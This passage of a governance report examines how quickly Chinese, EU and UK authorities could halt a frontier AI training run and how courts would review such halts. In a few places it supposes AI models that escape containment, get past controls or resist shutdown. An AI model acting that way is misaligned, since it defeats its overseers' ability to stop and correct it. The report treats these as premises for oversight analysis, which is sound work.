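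The other two directors could outvote Wu on some issues. He could probably have a video removed within minutes, but to stop a training run he would have to call a board meeting, object to the run as a matter of strategy and win over another director. His rights applied only to the subsidiary. Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, told the US Congress that the Party had no voting rights in ByteDance. Business Insider India contrasted his statement with the stake in the Chinese unit. ByteDance told the Financial Times that this unit had no say in its global operations. That could matter for a halt if ByteDance trains its models abroad. The newspaper reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres.

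Less is known about the other stakes. On 4 January 2023, a CAC fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. The NZ Herald's sources said the aim was tighter control of content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. Ye reports in *Beijing takes ‘golden share’ in a Tencent subsidiary, records show* that another state-controlled entity paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of a Tencent subsidiary in October 2023. The rights attached to that stake are not public. The state broadcaster holds 1% of the main Chinese unit of Kuaishou, a video company, but Kuaishou has said the broadcaster has no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report cited by Sayari.

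A special management share is also slow to arrange. Ye notes that ByteDance agreed to its share in late 2019, about a year and a half before the stake was registered. The state could not rely on creating one after discovering a dangerous training run.

### Interviews and unwritten guidance

Regulators can approach a company much faster by summoning its executives to an "interview", where officials describe the problem and tell the company what to change. Several laws provide for interviews, but an interview may not produce a written decision. Officials also give "window guidance", which is spoken advice about what a company should buy, lend or publish. They can easily change or deny this guidance because there may be no record of it. The company may not know whether the guidance is a suggestion or an order.

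The CAC is especially well placed to use these methods because its officials can speak for both the government and the Party. It is a government regulator and also the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary.

In September 2026 the CAC used interviews against leading AI developers. On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models, and said that two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. The CAC summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on these two, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. It sent officials to their offices to question senior executives and staff because it feared that military, police and company secrets had reached the United States (The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot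 AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*). These accounts all rely on anonymous sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The press reported the visits within two weeks of the accusation, but does not appear to have reported an order to suspend a service or training run.

The closest known case of official guidance affecting training concerned the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. When technical problems delayed the model, DeepSeek stopped following this advice and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, while using Huawei's for inference. The officials had influenced a training run but had not tried to stop it.

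### State money, computing power and travel

State investors can refuse a company more money, or offer it only if the company changes its plans. This would do little to stop a training run the company had already paid for. Investors would have more influence earlier, when the company was raising money for chips.

The Party could halt an AI developer's work faster if a state-owned company controlled the developer's machines. China's large state-owned telecoms companies own data centres and rent out computing power, and the Party appoints their leaders. Beijing could tell a telecoms company's Party committee to disconnect a developer, and the committee could pass the instruction to the data centre without the developer's consent. This would not work directly against a developer with its own cluster, such as the one built by High-Flyer, the investment firm that founded DeepSeek, but that developer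 would still depend on a state-owned electricity grid.

The state also has some control over which chips developers can buy. In 2026 President Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Such a refusal could slow future training, but a developer could keep using the chips it already had.

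By May 2026, officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval to go abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. The number affected is unknown. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission.

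These limits could stop a team from leaving China to restart a halted project. They also give executives another reason to cooperate. But The Straits Times warns that ambitious engineers may respond by moving abroad earlier in their careers, before officials start watching them.

### What is known about DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu

DeepSeek has a state shareholder with no known power to stop its work. In June 2026, China's national AI fund invested about $150 million directly in the company, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That would buy about 0.25% of DeepSeek at the $59.2 billion valuation in Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Most other outside investors put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Decoder's *DeepSeek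 takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, but stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* says Reuters could not verify this.

Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the investment, so the fund could not outvote him. The fund might have a veto or a board seat like the one at ByteDance, but no such terms are public. Powerful state-backed institutions also joined a later funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

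Moonshot's documented links to the state are the CAC's visit and a reported rule requiring the company to get government approval before accepting American investment. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says the same rule covers ByteDance and StepFun, another AI developer. Officials could use the rule to influence Moonshot when the company raises money, but it gives them no direct control over a training run in progress.

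Zhipu has closer financial ties to local governments than DeepSeek does. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest a total of about 1.8 billion yuan in it. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax are also listed in Hong Kong, where companies must normally disclose events that would significantly affect their share price. An order to abandon a major model would therefore be harder to keep secret at Zhipu than at DeepSeek.

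DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu probably each employ at least three Party members and so should have a Party organisation. But there appears to be no public evidence that one has approved or stopped a training run at any of the three, although people often assume that every Chinese AI developer has a Party committee that can overrule its managers. A special management share is not publicly documented at any of these companies either.

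DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly complied with a new formal requirement. On 16 October 2026, two ministries began requiring temporary registration for exports of certain technologies, including some licences to use Chinese AI abroad (Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026)). Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said both companies had registered, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*. Registration allowed them to continue doing business, so they had little reason to resist.

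### How quickly companies complied

Four better-known cases show how long compliance can take when officials want something to stop. Each count below starts from the first public or reported official move, which may have followed private discussions.

| Case | First official move | Compliance | Days | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Summons, 2 November 2020 | Listing suspended, 3 November | 1 | A share sale |
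| Didi | Security review, 2 July 2021 | App removed from stores, 4 July | 2 | New downloads |
| Nvidia chips | Instruction to buyers, 15–17 September 2025 | Buyers stop testing and orders by 17 September | 2 at most | Purchases of one type of chip |
| Manus | Investigation announced, 8 January 2026 | Meta cuts operational ties by 12 June | 155 | Foreign ownership and data sharing |

Two days before Ant Group was due to sell at least $34 billion of shares, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended its listing, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half of the sale. Four financial regulators had summoned Ant's founder, Jack Ma, and two executives the day before the Shanghai suspension. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale after Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. Regulators then spent more than two years restructuring Ant's business.

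**Didi**, China's largest ride-hailing company, lost access to new users days after listing in New York, though existing users could still book rides. It returned to app stores in January 2023, about 18 months after its removal. The case is also evidence that companies do not always follow informal guidance. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC had suggested that Didi delay its listing and check its network security, but the company went ahead.

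**The Nvidia case** is harder to date because the instruction was not public. On 17 September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The companies had already told suppliers to stop. The report came 48 days after the CAC summoned Nvidia over a different chip on 31 July, if that summons is taken as the starting point.

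Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The company began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion in December 2025. Several Chinese agencies reviewed the sale and stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country in March (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). China's planning commission ordered the companies to undo the deal on 27 April (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

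That order came 109 days after the investigation began. Forty-six days later, Meta had cut operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, 215 days after the investigation began, Manus told users it was returning to independent operation. It planned to delete some users' data from the Meta period, but the service continued (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

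In the Ant and Didi cases, a stock exchange or an app store could carry out the instruction, and the result was publicly visible. If a developer controls the machines it uses for training, there is no equivalent third party to stop the run. Officials would need to visit the data centre or check its electricity use to confirm that the run had stopped.

### Would an AI developer obey within hours?

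Some research on Chinese governance supports the view that a private company would comply almost immediately. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Milhaupt and Zheng argue that private ownership does not protect large Chinese companies from state control outside the formal rules, because they depend on official goodwill to grow. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the Party increasingly puts its own security ahead of economic growth and expects private companies to be politically loyal. Both works give reasons to expect that Liang would not openly defy an instruction from Xi, though neither claims that an AI developer would stop within hours.

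Quiet disobedience is more plausible. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company even though they must have known Beijing would object. Asianet Newsable describes one example involving the movements and identity numbers of people in police records. A developer might similarly tell officials that it had stopped a run while continuing a smaller version on other machines. This would be a serious risk, but the developer might take it if it expected to lose its lead to a competitor.

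An instruction could also be too vague. Didi seems to have treated the CAC's suggestion as optional. A laboratory told to "improve safety" might keep training while it wrote new procedures. To get compliance within hours, officials would probably have to name the training run, tell the company to stop it and make clear that senior leaders supported the instruction.

### Would the leadership decide in time?

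Fragmented authority could delay that instruction. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study based largely on the energy sector, Lieberthal and Oksenberg found that power below the top leadership was divided between bodies that could not give each other binding orders. These bodies often had to bargain until they agreed or senior leaders intervened. The Manus review took months, which fits this account, though some of that time may have gone to investigation and diplomacy with Washington.

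According to Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), Chinese agencies are reluctant to act against technology companies that the leadership favours, so problems can grow until top leaders notice and order a harsh response. On this view, the delay comes before the order rather than after it. Zhang also argues, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that China's leniency towards the AI industry could let regulation fall behind and lead to accidents.

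Local governments may add to the delay. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu would each have a financial reason to hope that a worrying report about Zhipu was wrong. They would be unlikely to defy a clear order from Beijing, but they could be slow to pass on bad news.

Officials may also lack the technical information they need. DeepSeek has adopted its own limits for cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. The company says it may withhold the weights of a model that reaches these limits unless its own analysis finds a safety margin. Actualno also cites a SemiAnalysis count that found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Officials may have seen other results privately, but the CAC appears to have begun its September investigation only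 after an American company published a report.

The leadership may be able to overcome these problems. Xi's commission can coordinate ministries, and the September 2026 version of China's AI safety framework warns that the most powerful models might resist being shut down. If a DeepSeek model escaped and damaged a power company, top leaders could learn of it the same day through the one-hour reporting rule, and DeepSeek would probably stop training soon afterwards.

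A dangerous test result on DeepSeek's own machines would be much less likely to produce a quick decision. Officials might not hear about it, and experts could disagree about what it meant. The leadership stopped Ant, Didi, the Nvidia purchases and the Manus sale to control finance and data or to keep technology in China. Halting DeepSeek's best model would work against one of the leadership's own aims, because it would help American competitors in a field that China wants to lead.

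## Could a court block or reverse a halt?

A court in Britain or the EU could reverse an unlawful halt order, but probably too late to save the training run. Suing does not normally suspend an order, and judges are reluctant to suspend one when a government says lives or national security are at risk. A full judgment can take years, while the training run in the earlier examples lasts 90 days. A Chinese company can also sue the agency that stopped it, but it has little chance of winning if the leadership supports the halt.

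### Annulment and interim relief in the EU

In Case B, the Commission might order Mistral to stop supplying its model in the EU. Under Article 263 TFEU, Mistral would have two months and ten days to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision. It could argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or used its power for an improper purpose. A hospital that relied on the model would find it harder to sue, because it would have to show that a decision addressed to Mistral concerned it directly and individually.

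If the Commission had used an interim measure, Mistral would probably start by challenging the doubtful legal basis of the implementing regulation. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but Mistral could still use Article 277 to argue that the regulation is invalid in a case against the interim measure.

An Article 93 request might be harder to challenge, because the court can annul only acts with binding legal effects. The Commission could argue that a request is not binding and that Mistral can sue only after being fined. Mistral would reply that a request is effectively binding if the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it. The EU courts do not appear to have decided this.

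Annulment cases usually last more than a year, so Mistral would more urgently need interim relief, meaning protection until the judgment. Under Article 278, a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the court can order a suspension. Under Article 279, it can order other temporary measures, such as letting Mistral continue to serve hospitals but not new customers. The General Court's president normally decides these requests and, in an extreme case, can suspend a decision within days, before the Commission has replied.

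Mistral would have to show that it had an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweighed the public interest in enforcing the decision. Lost revenue is not normally irreparable, because the company can be compensated later, unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. Mistral might be able to show this if most of its customers were in the EU, but a larger American company would struggle to.

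Amazon met the first two conditions but still lost. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a register of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law. The public interest in halting a model that might help people attack hospitals would be much stronger than the interest in publishing an advertising register.

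### Rights under the EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would give Mistral further arguments. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, although the EU courts allow governments to restrict it in many ways. Article 17 protects property and requires fair compensation when the state takes it. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence and be proportionate.

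Article 41 gives a company the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against it. The courts have allowed the hearing to come after a first decision to freeze someone's assets, because a warning would give the person time to move the money. The Commission could make a similar argument about model weights, which a developer can copy abroad in hours, but the argument would be weaker for a large cluster of chips. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court, so Mistral could demand at least an outline of any secret evidence.

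The Charter always binds the Commission, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. To rely on the Charter against a French requisition, Mistral would have to show that EU law applied, for example because the requisition restricted its ability to serve customers in other member states.

### How much scientific proof a court needs

The leading EU case on acting before the science is settled concerns animal feed. In December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics used to make livestock grow faster. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Pfizer was the only producer of one of the four antibiotics, virginiamycin. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

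Pfizer asked for the ban to be suspended, but the court's president refused in June 1999. The Court of First Instance (2002), now the General Court, upheld the ban more than three years later. According to the summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's complaints, including those about the risk assessment and the reasons given for the ban.

The court held that an authority can act before scientists have proved a danger is real, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The authority must first obtain a scientific risk assessment from independent experts. *Precautionary Principle* explains that this duty remains even when there is too little data for a full assessment, and that the experts must then use the best data available. The authority may reject their advice, as the Council did, but its reasons must rest on evidence of comparable scientific quality.

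For a frontier model, an evaluation by the AI Office could serve as the risk assessment. If the testers found that the model could break into hospital networks but disagreed about whether its safeguards would hold, the Commission could probably still act. The risk would look more hypothetical if the Commission had only a general forecast that models of a certain size may become dangerous. Mistral could also argue that biologists have long-established ways to measure antibiotic resistance, whereas experts still dispute what tests of AI models show. And the Council was banning a finished product, while nobody can be sure what a half-trained model will eventually be able to do.

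### Proportionality when experts disagree

A judge would use a proportionality test to decide whether the danger justified the halt. The EU version asks whether a measure suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and avoids excessive harm. The British version has four questions, which Lord Reed set out in the Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat* judgment (2013). Lord Justice Singh quotes them in full in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025).

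Imagine that ministers have stopped Google DeepMind's training run for 30 days. The AI Security Institute says that the model can attack water companies and that its containment is failing, but DeepMind's experts say that the institute's tests were unrealistic. The four questions might work out as follows:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Protecting the water supply clearly is, even if experts disagree about how likely an attack is.
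2. Is the halt rationally connected to the aim? DeepMind might argue that the danger comes from the saved copy that the institute tested, which would still exist. Ministers would have a good answer if the order also secured that copy and if more training would probably make the model more dangerous.
3. Could a less intrusive measure work without unacceptably compromising the aim? DeepMind could offer to disconnect the machines from the internet and let government testers supervise the run. Ministers would need to explain why this would not be enough, perhaps because the model had already got past similar controls.
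4. Do the effects on the company outweigh the benefits? At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost $14.4 million over 30 days. Alphabet could afford that, though losing a month to its competitors might cost it much more.

The third question would probably decide the case. Singh explains that judges must assess proportionality themselves, not just ask whether the minister's view was rational. But they give special weight to the judgement of a decision-maker with relevant expertise, especially on national security. So a judge would be unlikely to prefer DeepMind's experts to the institute's just because they seemed slightly more persuasive. Judges would probably defer less to ministers who had ignored the institute's advice.

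*Bank Mellat* shows that a court can strike down an order that targets one company without a good reason. In October 2009 the Treasury banned British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it believed the bank had helped to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, because the Treasury could not justify singling out Bank Mellat when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. By six votes to three, it also held that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case before imposing the ban. Lord Reed, whose four questions the courts still use, would have upheld the ban.

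DeepMind could make the same complaint if ministers let another developer keep training an equally dangerous model in Britain. Ministers could answer it with evidence that only DeepMind's containment was failing.

### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

The French government's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, a French Pacific territory, shows how a government can lose in court after achieving its aim. Riots began there on 13 May 2024. The next day the prime minister decided to block TikTok, which people had used to spread calls for violence. The block began on 15 May.

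Two campaign groups and three individuals applied to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 17 May. They used an urgent procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms, in which the judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours. The judge held a hearing on 21 May and rejected the applications on 23 May, according to the Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 494320* (2024) and its English summary, *TikTok in New Caledonia*.

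The judge found that the applicants had not shown that the block had immediate, concrete consequences for them, and he did not decide whether it was lawful. He noted that other social networks and the press remained available, and that the government had promised to lift the block once order returned. The prime minister lifted it on 29 May. La Quadrature du Net, one of the campaign groups, complained in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that access returned more than 24 hours after the state of emergency had ended.

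On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the decision. It accepted that the riots were serious enough to justify a temporary block, since no other technical solution was immediately available. But the prime minister had blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest continued. The court said he should have limited the block to the time needed to find a less restrictive alternative, such as disabling some of TikTok's features.

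The ruling came 307 days after the block had ended, too late to restore the two weeks without TikTok. The government had to pay €3,000 in legal costs to each of the two groups and €3,000 to the individuals jointly. But the applicants won a rule that limits future governments. If France stopped a training run, the government would be wise to set an end date and keep checking whether Mistral could continue safely under supervision.

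Mistral would also be better placed than the TikTok users to prove urgency, because it could show a judge its idle chips and the customers it was about to lose. The judge would then have to weigh those losses against the danger.

In that case, the prime minister relied on a doctrine of "exceptional circumstances" that the French courts developed during the First World War, as the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access to a social network* explains. He did not use the 1955 emergency law, which allows the interior minister to block online services only if they incite or glorify terrorism. The doctrine allows indispensable measures in a grave crisis when existing law does not let the government respond. It might support a halt if an escaped model were disabling hospitals, but it would be hard to use against a run that had harmed nobody,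 particularly since the government could requisition the machines.

### Investment orders and secret evidence in the UK

A company can challenge a final order under the National Security and Investment Act only by judicial review, and must normally file within 28 days. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, brought the first case to reach judgment. In January 2021 it paid £100 for a company, later named Upp, that was to build a broadband network in eastern England. An official had told the group that she "could not imagine" ministers calling in the investment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ministers called it in and, in December 2022, ordered LetterOne to sell Upp.

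In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), LetterOne argued that less intrusive measures would have been enough, including restrictions on its access to Upp's sites and data, government approval of directors and independent audits. Mrs Justice Farbey held that these measures would not have protected national security adequately. By then LetterOne had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2, so even a victory would have left it with a claim for money.

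Officials had compared the possible measures by their effectiveness, enforceability, cost and likely compliance. A similar written comparison would help ministers defend choosing a halt over the supervised run DeepMind offered.

In cases like this, the government can ask the court for a closed material procedure, in which judges consider secret evidence without showing it to the company or its lawyers. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the company's interests in the closed hearing, but they generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the company. That would be a particular problem in an AI case, because DeepMind's engineers might be best able to find an error in a test. Ministers may be able to disclose the institute's results and keep only the intelligence sources secret.

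A second case shows how hard it is to suspend an order. On 5 November 2024, ministers ordered FTDI Holding, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its 80.2% share in a British chip company. FTDI Holding sued on 3 December, the last day allowed, and asked the court to suspend the order. A judge held a first hearing three days later, and the government extended a deadline to let both sides prepare. The court refused the suspension on 17 January 2025.

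In *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Singh and Chamberlain, 2025), the court refused to suspend a government order requiring a sale while the company challenged it. To win a suspension, the company needed at least a serious case to argue. The judges then considered whether damages would be an adequate remedy and which side would suffer more if their temporary decision proved wrong. They accepted that money would not fully compensate the company. But a suspension would have prolonged the security risk, and they had to respect the government's view of that risk unless it was irrational or otherwise unlawful. They also expected to hear the full case before the company had to take any irreversible step towards a sale. An AI developer could not rely on such a timetable if an order stopped its training run immediately.

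On 25 July 2025, the High Court dismissed the challenge in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* despite accepting that there had been a procedural flaw, according to Zar in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime insufficient to invalidate decision*. A minor mistake in a halt order might not invalidate it either.

### Emergency regulations and the Human Rights Act

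British courts have more power over emergency regulations than over an Act of Parliament. Regulations made under the Civil Contingencies Act count as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, even when they change an existing Act, so a court can strike them down if they violate human rights. A court can also strike them down if the conditions for an emergency were not met. If Parliament instead passed an Act to stop DeepMind's run, a court could declare it incompatible with human rights but could not overturn it.

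The *Belmarsh* case shows the difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, declared the detention law incompatible with human rights by eight votes to one, but it could not release the men held under it. The power remained in force until Parliament replaced it in March 2005.

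To pass the law, the government had formally suspended part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which is called derogating. Article 15 of the Convention permits this during a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Eight of the nine judges were prepared to accept that such an emergency existed. But the majority struck down the derogation order because the government could not explain why it needed to detain foreign suspects when it left equally dangerous British ones free.

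The judges' deference on the emergency would encourage ministers who had only a forecast of harm from AI. But a derogation would not remove the Civil Contingencies Act's separate requirement that an emergency be at least "about to occur". Ministers would seldom need to derogate to stop a training run, because the Convention already lets governments place proportionate restrictions on property rights, but they might consider it if they wanted to detain engineers.

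### Who pays if the halt was lawful

Article 1 of the Convention's First Protocol protects property and distinguishes between taking it and controlling its use. Taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. Controlling its use does not normally require compensation, even if the owner suffers serious financial loss.

A temporary halt would probably count as control, because DeepMind would still own its chips and its model. If officials destroyed the weights, DeepMind would have a much better claim. The court would then have to value an unfinished model, perhaps based on what DeepMind had spent on the run.

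LetterOne's appeal suggests that British judges would be reluctant to award compensation. The group had invested £143.7 million in Upp and said it had sold the company for far less than its true value because buyers knew it had no choice. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed its claim for compensation. Singh thought the case was about control of property, but he was prepared to assume that the order had taken property away. But LetterOne had been able to choose a buyer and keep the proceeds, and he held that Parliament and ministers had wide discretion over compensation. He also noted that ministers can offer financial assistance after a final order.

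Winning a case does not guarantee compensation either. In 2013 the Commission blocked the American parcel company UPS from buying its Dutch competitor TNT. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, after FedEx had bought TNT, but in 2022 it rejected UPS's claim for damages. To recover money from the EU, a company must prove that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the company, and that the breach caused its loss.

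### Suing a Chinese agency

China's written law resembles European law on some of these points. The Administrative Litigation Law lets a company sue an agency that suspends its business, and a court can suspend the order if the order would cause irreparable loss and suspending it would not harm the public interest. But Chinese courts operate under Party leadership, so a judge would be unlikely to overrule a halt that senior leaders had approved. DeepSeek could not use this law against a Party committee, and it would struggle to challenge a spoken warning with no written decision. If the CAC stopped the run through a data security review, the Data Security Law would make the decision final. A founder who depends on official goodwill also has good reason not to sue.

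### Whether review makes Europe too slow

Some evidence suggests that court review slows governments before anyone sues. Rees-Mogg gave the risk of a legal challenge as a reason not to use the Civil Contingencies Act against Covid-19. An official who expects to defend a halt in court may spend another week collecting evidence while training continues. Courts also sometimes suspend orders, as the Irish High Court did when TikTok challenged the ban on sending users' data to China.

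In the cases below, however, no court suspended the order before the main judgment.

| Case | Order | Ruling on suspension | Main judgment | Days from order to judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok block | 14 May 2024 | Refused, 23 May 2024 | 1 April 2025 | 322 | Unlawful, but already over |
| FTDI | 5 November 2024 | Refused, 17 January 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 262 | Upheld |
| LetterOne | 19 December 2022 | None reported | 20 November 2024 | 702 | Upheld; company already sold |
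| Pfizer | 17 December 1998 | Refused, 30 June 1999 | 11 September 2002 | 1,364 | Upheld |

In Germany, by contrast, a challenge automatically suspends most administrative orders. But an authority can prevent this by giving written reasons why its order must take effect immediately, and urgent police orders take effect immediately even if challenged. If officials switched off Mistral's machines in Frankfurt, Mistral would probably have to ask a court to let it restart them.

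On this evidence, court review is a greater obstacle to a long or poorly prepared halt than to a short one. A government with a specific test result could stop a training run for 30 days, and the order would probably stay in force until it expired. Slow review is worse for the company, which could lose a training run because of a faulty test and wait a year for a court to rule in its favour.

Court review is still valuable because officials can be wrong about a model and may be tempted to keep an order in place after the danger has passed. The threat of a later judgment gives them a reason to record their evidence and consider alternatives, but it does little for a company whose chips are idle now. A new law could provide a faster check by limiting an order to a few days unless a judge heard both sides and allowed it to continue. Ireland's short interim orders in data protection cases already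 work similarly.
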